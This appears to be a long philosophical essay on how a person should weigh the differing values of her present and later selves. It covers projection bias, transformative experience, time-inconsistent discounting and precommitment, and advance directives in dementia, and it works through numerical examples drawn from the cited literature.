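Suppose Aneri's α is 0.5. She rates police work 3 now and would rate it 8 as a police officer, so she predicts that her later rating will be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. Police work also scored 5.5, by the same arithmetic, when Aneri gave her present and later selves equal weight. But a weight expresses how much her later rating should count, while α measures how wrong she is about what that rating will be. If she learned that she would rate the job 8 as an officer, she would have to give up her prediction of 5.5, but she could still give her two selves equal weight.

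Loewenstein and his co-authors treat projection bias as an error because a person who has it is trying to maximise her true utility over time and gets less of it than she could. For example, if she gets used to whatever she spends, high spending today makes the same spending less satisfying later. She underestimates this effect, so she plans to spend too much early in life, even though she gives her younger self no extra weight. As her habit grows, she is likely to spend even more than she planned, and she may put off retiring to pay for it.

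Aneri could also make both adjustments at once by applying her later self's weight, w, to a biased forecast. The officer's true rating then has an effective weight of (1 − α)w, which must be more than 0.8 for her to choose police work. If α is 0.5, she won't choose it even if she gives her later self all the weight. A friend who saw her turn down police work could not tell from that choice whether she had discounted her later values or mispredicted them.

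If Aneri knew her α, she could work backwards from 5.5 to 8. But Loewenstein and colleagues accept that α may differ between kinds of change, since a person may foresee thirst better than addiction. So Aneri can conclude that her forecast is probably too close to her present rating, but she can't tell by how much.

### Snacks, mugs and winter clothes

Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a Mars bar, over an apple or a banana.

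| State when choosing | Will be hungry | Will have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten | 56% | 26% |

The workers anticipated that hunger would affect what they wanted, but their hunger when choosing also affected their choices. Suppose the workers whose present and future states matched, at 78% and 26%, chose what they would really want. A full adjustment for a change in hunger would then be 52 points. Hungry workers choosing for after lunch adjusted by only 36 points, which gives an α of about 0.3. Workers who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon adjusted by 30 points, which gives an α of about 0.4. These estimates are rough because the percentages count people and don't measure utilities.

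The hungry workers may have chosen by their present tastes without predicting anything, but a coffee mug experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) rewarded people for accurate predictions. On average, owners wanted $6.37 to sell their mug, and people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, so each group's guess moved only a little more than halfway from its own price to the other group's. They were predicting other people's prices, but Loewenstein and Adler (1995) found a similar error when people predicted their own. People who imagined owning a mug named a lower selling price than they did once they had it.

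Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) looked for the bias outside the laboratory, in catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing. The temperature on the day someone orders a coat is a poor guide to how useful the coat will be over the winter. If people order on cold days partly because they feel cold, they should later return more of those orders. The researchers estimated that a 30°F lower temperature on the order date raised the probability of a return by 3.95%. The effect is small, though returns probably understate the mistake, since many people keep clothes they regret buying.

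Research on *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own feelings, has found similar errors about larger changes. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people not on dialysis predicted that life on it would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives 0.56. The two groups might be using the scale differently, which is the same problem of comparing utilities between selves. But when other researchers made such scales more precise, the gap grew. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without one, and then followed the same patients over time. Those who got a kidney were less well off than they had predicted, and those who didn't were better off.

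People seem to underestimate how far they will adapt, and prompting them to think about adaptation can bring their predictions about life with a medical condition closer to what patients report. Research finds that people predict the direction of change correctly, though noise may be an exception. People expect to get used to it, but some studies find that they become more irritated.

### The end-of-history illusion

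Most of this evidence concerns appetites and feelings, but Aneri needs to predict how much she will value conformity. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their values, personalities and tastes. Some people reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The researchers called this the *end-of-history illusion*. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band they had liked best ten years earlier.

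The main weakness of this comparison is that it sets predictions against memories. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap could appear even when their predictions are accurate. Haas and Omura (2022) found a larger gap among Americans than among Japanese participants.

Predicting that one's values will stay the same can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to care more or less about security in ten years may give today's level as her best guess, while being almost sure that it will be wrong. When deciding, she needs to consider the two possibilities separately, because they may favour different options.

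### Can anyone value parenthood in advance?

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that a person can't work out beforehand what value some experiences will have for her, which is a stronger claim than that people predict badly. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. Frank Jackson's example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. However much she knows about the physics of colour, she learns something new when she first sees red. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is also epistemically transformative, and that it often changes a person's values too.

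Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, set out Paul's argument in steps. A person can't know the *subjective value* of becoming a parent, meaning the value of what it will be like for her. This value plays the central role in her decision, so she can't rank having a child against remaining childless, and without a ranking she can't choose rationally. Paul concludes that the choice falls outside the scope of rationality, not that it is irrational. She makes an exception for someone with an overriding reason other than subjective value, such as a king who needs an heir.

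This would be worse for Aneri than projection bias, because people can at least adjust a biased forecast in the right direction, while on Paul's view someone facing a transformative experience has no forecast to adjust.

Paul suggests that people should instead ask how much they value discovering what the new life and the new self would be like. Someone who wants to find out what parenthood is like, whether or not she will enjoy it, has a reason to have a child. She already has this desire, so she doesn't need to predict her later values. The proposal is therefore close to the decision-time rule and has a similar weakness. The discovery may take a few months, but she will be a parent for the rest of her life, and her curiosity is little evidence of how good those years will be. She would also discover something by growing old without children.

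### Treating an unknown value as a risk

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that expected utility theory was designed for uncertainty and can handle this kind as well. Someone who doesn't know how much she will value being a parent can list the possible utilities and give each a credence, as she would for the weather:

V(a) = Σᵤ u × P(the utility of a is u)

Suppose her credence is 0.4 that parenthood will have a utility of 2 for her and 0.6 that it will have a utility of 4. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. If a childless life has a utility of 3, she should have a child. Under an aggregate rule, she would calculate her later self's expected utility in this way and then weight it as before.

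She can list the possibilities without being able to imagine them, because she needs only the possible utilities, which are numbers. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) discusses the objection that she can't list what she can't imagine, using the example of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. Someone who has never tried it can list the familiar tastes it might have, but it might taste like nothing he has ever eaten. He can still think it 30% likely that he will hate Vegemite without having any idea what hating it would be like.

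In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) questions whether the utilities can be measured. The standard method compares gambles with a guaranteed outcome, but mountaineers value climbing partly because it is risky, so climbing without the risk would be a different experience. Randell thinks this is true of many transformative experiences, including becoming a teacher, where someone may take pride in having stayed committed when she could have become cynical. The objection is strong for climbing Everest, but it matters less for a prospective parent who sees the risks only as a drawback.

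### Learning from other people

The natural source for these credences is the testimony of people who have had the experience. In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (2017), Pettigrew imagines that 10% of parents give being a parent a utility of 10, 60% give it 3 and 30% give it −12. If he uses these percentages as his credences and is certain that an application to adopt a child would succeed, the expected utility of applying is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. If not applying has a utility of 0, he should not apply, even though 70% of parents are glad to be parents. The result depends heavily on how unhappy the other 30% are. If their utility were −8 instead of −12, the expected utility of applying would be 0.4 and he should apply.

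Whether parents are glad to have had children may be the hardest thing to learn from testimony, because many societies put pressure on parents to say that they are happy. We can allow for this by estimating how many parents hide their feelings, though an error in the estimate would affect the answer. For example, if 85% of parents say they are glad, but half of those who aren't glad also say they are, the true figure is 70%.

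Paul herself objects that a decision based on such statistics would not be authentic, because a person would be letting data about others settle a question that she should answer from her own point of view. Pettigrew replies that he consults other parents to learn about himself. If he found that the parents in a survey had very different values from his in every other part of life, he would stop relying on their answers. Someone who simply deferred to the majority would have no reason to do that. Pettigrew's reply seems right, and it also explains why it makes sense for Aneri to talk to police officers who once cared about self-direction as much as she does.

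The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different objection, which Pettigrew discusses in the same paper. She holds that a credence can give a person reasons to act only if it amounts to knowledge. Suppose someone knows that 0.7% of people die each year and concludes that Pettigrew has a 0.7% chance of dying this year. Pettigrew is also a man of thirty-five, and the rate for such men may be quite different. Unless the person can rule that out, they don't know that his chance is 0.7%. A prospective parent is in the same position, because the figures for all parents may not hold for adoptive parents, or for parents with little support from their families. Moss thinks such possibilities are relevant when a choice is as important as whether to become a parent.

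Pettigrew agrees that copying a single statistic would be a mistake, and goes further than Moss by saying that the resulting credences would not even be justified. But he thinks a person can include her doubts in the calculation. Suppose an anxious person thinks it equally likely that anxious parents are like other parents or that only 40% of them give parenthood a utility of 3 and 50% give it −12. The expected utility is −0.8 in the first case and −3.8 in the second, so she can average the two to get −2.3 without ruling out either case.

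Pettigrew also argues that Moss's standard is too demanding. If a treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial, a doctor can't rule out that people like her next patient do worse, but the trial still gives her a reason to use the treatment. Moss could say that knowledge is an ideal to aim for. Pettigrew replies that a well-justified belief that rain is at least 90% likely may be more useful than knowing that it is at least 50% likely. Still, Moss's objection shows that a precise total such as −0.8 can give the impression that a person has more evidence than she does. If her evidence allows a range of credences, some favouring having a child and others favouring remaining childless, either choice is plausibly reasonable.

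### How much does it matter what it will be like?

Reuter and Messerli accept that people can't know the subjective value of a transformative experience, but deny that this value usually decides the choice. In their example, a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, the costs 0.35 and what having a child will be like 0.25. Her partner wants a child very much, so on that consideration having a child scores 1 and remaining childless scores 0. The costs are evenly balanced, so each option scores 0.5 on them. Overall, having a child scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Remaining childless scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, even if all the unknown subjective value is assigned to it, so she can rank the options without knowing what parenthood is like.

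Subjective value could always reverse the ranking if its weight were above 0.5, and it can do so at lower weights when the other considerations are evenly matched. The model also assumes that no consideration can favour an option by more than 1. Paul argues that subjective value can swamp everything else, as it might for a parent who turned out to be miserable every day. *Rational transformative decision-making* acknowledges this problem and proposes that someone who wants a transformative outcome can limit the risk by using what she knows from her earlier transformative decisions. This helps someone who has already emigrated and changed careers more than someone facing her first such choice.

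To find out what weights people use, Reuter and Messerli asked participants how they would decide whether to have a child, become a vampire or stay on an Earth ruled by aliens. In *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) repeated the parenthood question with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. Participants in both studies rated the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10.

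| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to change as a person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

In Reuter and Messerli's ratings, what parenthood will feel like gets nearly 8 out of 10, which suggests that people care about it. If we turn the ratings into weights that add up to 1, it gets about 0.17, but this figure depends on how many other considerations are on the list. Reuter and Messerli also report that the vampire case was the only one in which people based their decision mainly on the value of discovery. This counts against Paul's proposal as a description of how people choose to become parents, but not as advice.

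Chituc and colleagues, who include Paul, think the ratings reflect what people can judge more than what they care about. Someone who knows nothing about diamonds may choose one by size and ignore its clarity, even though he would care about clarity if he could recognise it. Psychologists call this the *evaluability bias*. To test for it, they asked participants to imagine spending 24 hours in a future where they had a child, and then returning with vivid memories of the day. Overall, 76% said they would go, and 91% of those would pay for it. The median offer was $150, though a few people offered far more, up to $10 million. Among those who wanted children but were unsure, 96% would go, compared with 47% of those certain they did not want children.

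These answers were about an imaginary machine and imaginary payments, and a day would reveal little about how parenthood changes friendships and careers over many years. Still, they are good evidence that people want to know what being a parent is like. They don't show that choosing without knowing must be irrational. On Pettigrew's approach, a person should be willing to pay for information that might change her decision. In the earlier example, the expected utility was 3.2 for having a child and 3 for remaining childless. If she could learn in advance how much she would value parenthood, she would have a child only if that value was 4, and her expected utility would rise to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. The information is therefore worth 0.4 to her. It would be worth nothing if she were already certain how much she would value parenthood.

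Both surveys asked people only to imagine the decision, so neither measured how accurately people foresee the values they will have as parents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* describes a newer approach in which researchers study people's accounts of transformative experiences in their own words, as Hechtlinger and colleagues did in 2024. It adds that researchers may need to follow people over time to capture lasting changes, as Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel did with the kidney patients.

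## What happens when later selves can undo the choice?

Fernando's pension agreement is binding, so his retired self can't cancel it. Most decisions are easier to undo. Aneri could resign from the police, and someone who saves at thirty for old age could spend the money at fifty. In such cases a person has to consider what her later selves will do as well as what they will value.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people can abandon their plans even if their tastes never change. He imagined someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over several years and can revise her plan. She gives a pleasure less weight the further off it is, so its weight grows as its date approaches.

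Suppose she counts a pleasure one year away half as much as one today, and a pleasure two years away 0.4 times as much. In 1956 she can plan for either 10 units of pleasure in 1957 or 15 in 1958. The first is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her and the second 0.4 × 15 = 6, so she plans to wait. But in 1957 the first is worth 10 and the second 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so she drops the plan and takes the 10 units, although she has learned nothing new and enjoys the same things as before. If she had discounted at a constant rate, so that a pleasure two years away counted a quarter as much as one today, she would have preferred the earlier pleasure both times (by 5 to 3.75, then by 10 to 7.5).

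Strotz proved that when discounting depends only on distance from the present, people are guaranteed to keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic choice*, experiments suggest that humans and other animals often don't discount this way. They prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, but switch when the smaller one gets close.

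Someone who doesn't foresee such a switch will keep breaking her plans, and Strotz calls her a spendthrift. If she does foresee it, she can *precommit*, by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which he calls *consistent planning*. Strotz precommitted by choosing to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this cost him interest. He thinks people would commit themselves more often if they were surer what they would want and what opportunities they would have.

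### The potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond discussed a potential addict. The man would most like to try a drug and then stop, but trying it will make him prefer to continue. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Start, then stop | Never start | Start and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| His utilities before starting | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| His utilities after starting | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A *naive* chooser ignores the coming change in his values. He sees that starting and then stopping has the highest utility, so he starts. He then prefers continuing to stopping by 3 to 2, so he continues and ends up with the outcome he originally ranked last.

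A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards. He predicts that he would continue if he started, so stopping isn't available to him. His first choice is between never starting, worth 2, and starting and continuing, worth 1, so he never starts.

A *resolute* chooser plans to start and then stop, and he stops as planned even though by then he prefers to continue. He gets the outcome to which he first gave a utility of 3.

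He could also bind himself. Suppose a clinic can make sure he stops, for a fee that would lower his utility by c. If he signs up before starting, he gets 3 − c, so a sophisticated chooser should sign up if c is less than 1. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a milder example with the same order of preferences. He wants to spend five minutes on social media, but after five minutes he will want to stay for thirty. He can install an app that logs him off, which is worthwhile if the app lowers his utility by less than the five minutes raise it.

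### Which self has authority?

The naive chooser simply makes a bad prediction when he assumes that his later self will carry out his plan. The sophisticated chooser lets each self decide by its own preferences when its turn comes, and treats the later decision as a fact to plan around. When he binds himself, he still expects his later self to disagree, but he takes away its power to act on that disagreement. Parfit's Russian case raises the question of whether he may do this to his later self. Only the resolute chooser thinks that the later self should obey the earlier one while it is still free to do otherwise.

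The case for resoluteness is that sophistication can leave a person worse off by the standards of both his earlier and later selves. The sophisticated addict never starts, but starting and then stopping has a higher utility than never starting, both before he starts (3 to 2) and afterwards (2 to 1). If he could trust himself to stop, he could have the better outcome without paying a clinic.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a person should keep a resolution if doing so leaves him better off than he would have been without making one. Without his resolution, the addict would never have started, and he now assigns that outcome a utility of 1. Keeping the resolution gives him 2, so he should stop.

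*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) replies that this argument works better for two people than for one person whose preferences change. Two farmers may each do better by helping with each other's harvest, even though the farmer whose crop comes in first will be tempted not to return the favour. His preferences stay the same throughout, so we can ask whether a policy of keeping his word serves them. Once the addict's preferences have changed, the best policy for him is to start and continue, which is worth 3 by his new preferences, so it isn't clear why he should compare stopping only with never having started.

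If the addict's craving misrepresents what he really values, then stopping is best by his real values, and the argument about resolutions isn't needed.

Pettigrew also objects that resolute choice would prevent people from ever acting on new preferences. Someone who planned her whole life at eighteen would have to follow that plan. He notes that we readily side with the earlier self when the change is brief, as with social media, but not when it is profound and lasting, as with parenthood. Suppose a woman agrees to foster a child for a year. She prefers this to not fostering, and prefers not fostering to adopting. By the end of the year she loves the child and wants to adopt. Her utilities could match those in the addict's table, yet few people would say she should keep to her plan. So we can't decide which self has authority from the order of someone's preferences alone. We also have to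 judge whether the change is a lapse or a reasonable change of mind.

### Paying twice

Many philosophers and economists think changing preferences are irrational because they can make people pay for nothing. Philosophers often use this kind of argument, called a money pump, against circular preferences. If Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, he will pay a dollar for each swap and end up three dollars poorer with the computer he started with.

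Pettigrew gives an example in which the preferences change over time instead. A woman's friend has spare tickets for two musicals this evening and offers her *In the Heights* for free. In the morning she prefers *Hamilton*, so she pays £5 to swap tickets. In the afternoon she prefers *In the Heights* and pays another £5 to swap back. She has now paid £10 for a ticket she could have had for free.

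Foresight can prevent this. If she knows in the morning that she will change her mind and that her friend will let her swap back, she can see that paying £5 for *Hamilton* will only leave her with *In the Heights* and £10 less, so she should decline. She is still at risk if she doesn't expect the change or the second offer. Sometimes foresight makes no difference to what a person does. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choosers make the same plan for consuming a single good. Under these conditions, someone with changing tastes behaves as if her tastes were fixed.

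The charge applies to the decision-time rule, because the woman's ranking of the musicals reverses when her present values do. The effect-time rule avoids it if she predicts her values correctly and doesn't discount, because in the morning she already scores the musicals by her evening values and so never pays for *Hamilton*. Projection bias could still cost her money if she underestimates the change in the morning and discovers its true size in the afternoon.

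But a rule can avoid this charge and still give bad advice. If the addict's new values will last and he scores each outcome by the values of the self who would live with it, starting and continuing scores 3 and each alternative scores 2. He starts and continues, so he never reverses his decision, but many of us would rather he had never started.

### Weights that move with the present

A weighted sum may or may not be open to the charge, depending on how the person sets the weights. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. Each brother cares somewhat about the others, but each new head has his own favourites.

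Pettigrew describes a similar change in Aneri, a police recruit a few days into training. She is considering two future posts, one with some autonomy and one with less. Suppose her present self assigns them utilities of 7 and 4, while the experienced officer she will become assigns them 4 and 8. Suppose also that she always gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever self is present at the time and 0.3 to the other.

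| When Aneri decides | Post with more autonomy | Post with less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 |
| Later | 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8 |

She may pay for the first post now and pay to leave it later. Both times, she takes into account both selves' utilities, which she foresaw, and follows the same policy of favouring the present self. Her total changes because that policy now favours a different self.

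If she gave the two selves equal weight at both times, the totals would be 5.5 and 6 whenever she decided, and she would never switch. Equal weights could also help the addict. Starting and then stopping would score 2.5 and each alternative 2, both before and after he started. He would stop because he still thought this plan the best compromise between his selves, without having to obey an earlier self.

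Pettigrew thinks equal weights are the only principled way to keep weights fixed for life. But he denies that reason requires them, because of the alienation and Stoic objections he raises. He therefore accepts that a person's aggregate preferences may change over time, and argues that this isn't irrational.

Aggregate preferences can also be unstable at a single time, as Matthias Hild showed for groups. Suppose someone considering adoption now assigns parenthood a utility of 2, whether the child turns out shy or outgoing. As a parent, she would assign 6 to having an outgoing child and −10 to having a shy one. She now thinks the two equally likely, but expects that as a doting parent she would be 90% confident that the child was outgoing. Her later self's utility for being a parent, without specifying the kind of child, is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10) = 4.4, and the average of her two selves'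 utilities is 3.2. If she instead lists the two kinds of child separately, the average is 4 for an outgoing child and −4 for a shy one, so adopting has an expected utility of 0 by her present credences. If both selves assign 1 to not adopting, she should adopt when the outcomes are described in less detail, but not when the two kinds of child are listed separately.

Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change the utilities that any past, present or possible future self assigns to them. In this example, the person should list the two kinds of child separately and decide not to adopt. The proposal removes the ambiguity, but listing everything that every possible self might care about would be hard in practice.

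### Ahmed's objection

The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses exploitability against Parfit's view that people may care less about later selves who are less connected to them. As Pettigrew reconstructs it, the argument has four steps:

1. A rational person's pattern of discounting looks the same from every date, so if she counts tomorrow half as much as today on Monday, she does the same on Tuesday.
2. Discounting by connectedness doesn't proceed at a constant rate, since connections fade fastest at first.
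3. Anyone whose discounting looks the same from every date but has no constant rate is exploitable.
4. Anyone who is exploitable is irrational.

The weights from Strotz's example show how the exploitation works. Suppose someone counts tomorrow's chocolate half as much as today's and chocolate in two days 0.4 times as much, and that every block adds the same utility. She is due 20 blocks on Tuesday and 20 on Wednesday. On Monday she agrees to give up 7 of Tuesday's blocks for 10 more on Wednesday, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.5 × 7. On Tuesday she gives up 11 of Wednesday's blocks for 6 more on Tuesday, because 6 is more than 0.5 × 11. She ends up with 19 blocks on each day instead of 20.

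If she would get the second offer only after accepting the first, she could protect herself by foreseeing the second and declining the first. But suppose she knows she will get the second offer either way. If she declines the first on Monday, she will still accept the second on Tuesday and end up with 26 blocks that day and 9 on Wednesday. On Monday she values this at 0.5 × 26 + 0.4 × 9 = 16.6. Making both trades would give her 19 blocks on each day, which she values at 17.1. So she makes both, knowing she will end up with less chocolate on both days than if she had made neither. To avoid this, she would have to bind herself in advance to decline the second offer, or resolve to decline it and stick to that.

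Pettigrew rejects the first step, because a person may be more closely connected to her next-day self on an important day than on an ordinary one. But he grants that someone whose days are all alike could discount by connectedness and be exploitable, so his reply depends on rejecting the fourth step.

He argues that being exploitable only means that a person would choose badly if she received a particular series of offers, which may never come. The woman with the theatre tickets would have saved money if she had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if she had been forced to make a final choice in the morning, with that preference she would have chosen the musical she actually wanted less at the time. No fixed preference does better in every case by the standards of both her morning and afternoon selves.

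He contrasts this with inconsistent credences. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. She will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet. She will also accept £4 in return for agreeing to pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. She loses at least £5 however tall Andi is. We can say that other credences would do better on average over all the bets she might face, because money is worth the same to her throughout. When preferences change, we have no single utility function for making that comparison.

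Pettigrew considers the reply that exploitation merely reveals that changing preferences are inconsistent with each other. He answers that we already knew the morning and afternoon preferences conflicted, and that the question was whether it is irrational for preferences to conflict across time.

This reply is convincing about the preferences, but the losses still matter. On both Monday and Tuesday, the person with the chocolate would rather have 20 blocks a day than 19, so we can say that her trades went badly without favoring either self. Similarly, the two farmers can both lose by failing to cooperate although neither has irrational preferences. Such losses give a person a reason to commit herself or to agree on fixed weights when she can do so easily, but they don't show that she was wrong to care less about distant selves.

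### People who discount at different rates

Combining utility functions can cause inconsistency even when the weights stay fixed. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved this in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) for a group whose members all receive the same stream of outcomes. If the members differ at all in how they discount the future, every method of combining their utility functions that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one member a dictator is time-inconsistent. This includes any weighted sum that gives some weight to at least two members who discount differently.

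*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* reports Jackson and Yariv's illustration of this, a household of two people called Constantine and Patience. Suppose that for each day's delay, Constantine multiplies utility by 0.5 and Patience by 0.8. They can each have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. If we add their valuations, today gets 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow gets 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so they shouldn't wait. If we move both dates back by a day, the earlier date gets 5 + 8 = 13 and the later one gets 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, so they should plan to wait. But when the earlier date arrives, the totals are 20 and 19.5 again, and they drop the plan. Each of them discounts at a constant rate and would keep to a plan if choosing alone. The household doesn't, because Constantine hardly cares about distant dates, so Patience's view dominates until those dates are close.

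An earlier version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), also reports laboratory experiments in which participants acted as "social planners". Three quarters were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

The result depends on the household resetting its members' weights to be equal each day. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes *time consistency*, which requires a plan that is best at one date to remain best at later dates, from *time invariance*, which requires preferences to stay the same when every date moves by the same amount. Someone who discounts at a constant rate meets both requirements, but a group whose members discount differently may have to give up one of them.

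*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) shows that the group can be consistent if the weights can change over time. On the second day, the household could multiply Constantine's utilities by 0.5 and Patience's by 0.8, the weights that the first day's plan implicitly gave them. The totals would still be 13 and 13.35, so the household would wait as planned. But if it kept doing this, Patience would have about 99% of the weight after ten days. According to *Decreasing Impatience* (2021), other economists avoid the conflict by weakening the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) instead looks for a time-consistent equilibrium in decisions about when to stop.

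In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv extend their result to one decision maker with several "personalities". This fits a person torn between a patient motive and an impatient one, since both motives are present throughout and concern the same life. It fits Aneri less well, because her selves are never present together. They also disagree about careers, and the theorem doesn't apply to them if they all discount at the same rate or not at all.

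The theorem would apply more directly to someone whose selves discount a shared stream of outcomes at different rates, if she recombined their valuations at each date using the same weights. Like the household, she could keep to her plans by carrying forward the weights implied by the original plan. But then her less patient selves, like Constantine, would gradually lose nearly all their influence, even when one of them was making the choice.

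## Which of a person's values count in medicine, law and public policy?

So far, the person choosing has also been the one who lives with the result. Doctors, courts and governments often choose for someone else, and they must also decide which of that person's values to use. They must then ask whether she agreed, whether she can still decide, and whether the people deciding for her have interests of their own.

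### Advance directives in dementia

In an advance directive, a person states how others should treat her if she loses the capacity to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She painted the same simple picture over and over, opened her mystery novel at a random page each day, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin supposes that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors treat it?

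Dworkin thinks the directive keeps its authority. He separates *experiential interests*, such as enjoying things and avoiding pain, from *critical interests*, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form critical interests, but he thinks the ones she had still affect how well her life goes, and an ending she would have hated can spoil it even if she enjoys every day. He also values autonomy because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do that, and she last did it by making her directive. Dworkin allows that we might have other good reasons to treat her pneumonia, but thinks treating it would violate her autonomy.

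In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the lawyer Rebecca Dresser replies that many people have no settled view of how their life as a whole should go and take it as it comes. People who sign directives often know little about living with dementia, and by the time they do, they can no longer reconsider. Dresser also uses Parfit's view of identity to ask why the person who signed the directive should control Margo's care when the two are so weakly connected. Her main point is that Margo is the patient who is ill now, and she enjoys her life.

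Agnieszka Jaworska defends the present patient differently in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely want them. Someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and people can think this without remembering their life story. Dr B, one of her examples, took pride in helping with a psychologist's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". Jaworska thinks carers should help such patients live by the values they still have, even when the patients can't work out how to do so themselves. The argument applies better to people in the earlier and middle stages than to Margo, who may no longer value anything in this sense.

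Suppose that, on a common scale, the earlier Margo gives leaving the pneumonia untreated 8 and treating it 2, while for the present Margo, who enjoys her life, treatment scores 6 and no treatment 0. The effect-time rule favours treatment. The decision-time rule gives no clear answer, because Margo made one decision when she signed and her doctors make another when she has pneumonia. Her values at the first favour no treatment, and her values at the second favour treatment. Under an aggregate rule that gives the present Margo a weight of w and the earlier Margo 1 − w, treatment scores 2(1 − w) + 6w = 2 + 4w and no treatment scores 8(1 − w). Her doctors should then treat her if w is more than 0.5.

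Dworkin would object to the sum itself, because he thinks Margo's critical interests belong to her whole life and are not just one self's opinion to weigh against another's. Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, takes the opposite view. He compares a person to a university department whose members take turns as head. Each head may favour her own projects a little but owes something to the others, and no member is the "real" department. If that is right, we can't set aside a self with dementia for betraying the person she really is.

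Pettigrew still thinks earlier values may sometimes count. Suppose a woman has always meant to leave her estate to her family, but in advanced dementia wants to give it to a charity that a carer has told her about. Her earlier selves made sacrifices to build up the estate, so they may have a claim on it. He finds such a claim less plausible when a lifelong vegetarian asks for meat or an atheist asks for a priest. Their earlier selves may have given up some pleasure or comfort, but that doesn't obviously oblige their later selves to do the same.

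Pettigrew then considers whether dementia itself gives us a reason to override later preferences. Dementia makes a person's beliefs about the effects of her choices less reliable, but he doubts that it makes her values less legitimate. For twenty years he has helped run a club for adults with cognitive disabilities, where helpers explain the consequences of a choice but aren't tempted to replace a member's aims with their own. He thinks carers should treat people with dementia the same way. If a former lawyer now enjoys colouring and dancing, she may have adapted to having fewer options by paying closer attention to what is good in them.

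This is a strong reason to give the vegetarian her meat. It helps less in deciding whether to treat Margo's pneumonia, because she may be unable to understand the choice between treatment and death, and so may have no preference about it to respect. Her enjoyment is good evidence that living longer would be pleasant for her. Dworkin never denied that, and the dispute is about whether it is enough reason to treat her.

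Since Margo can't set the weights herself, somebody else has to. Relatives may be exhausted, may expect to inherit, or may want to keep her alive for their own sake, and a nursing home has costs to cover. A clear written directive limits what such people can do in her name, which is a reason to follow it even if we doubt that earlier selves have special authority. But they can also use a directive to justify withholding treatment while she is plainly enjoying herself.

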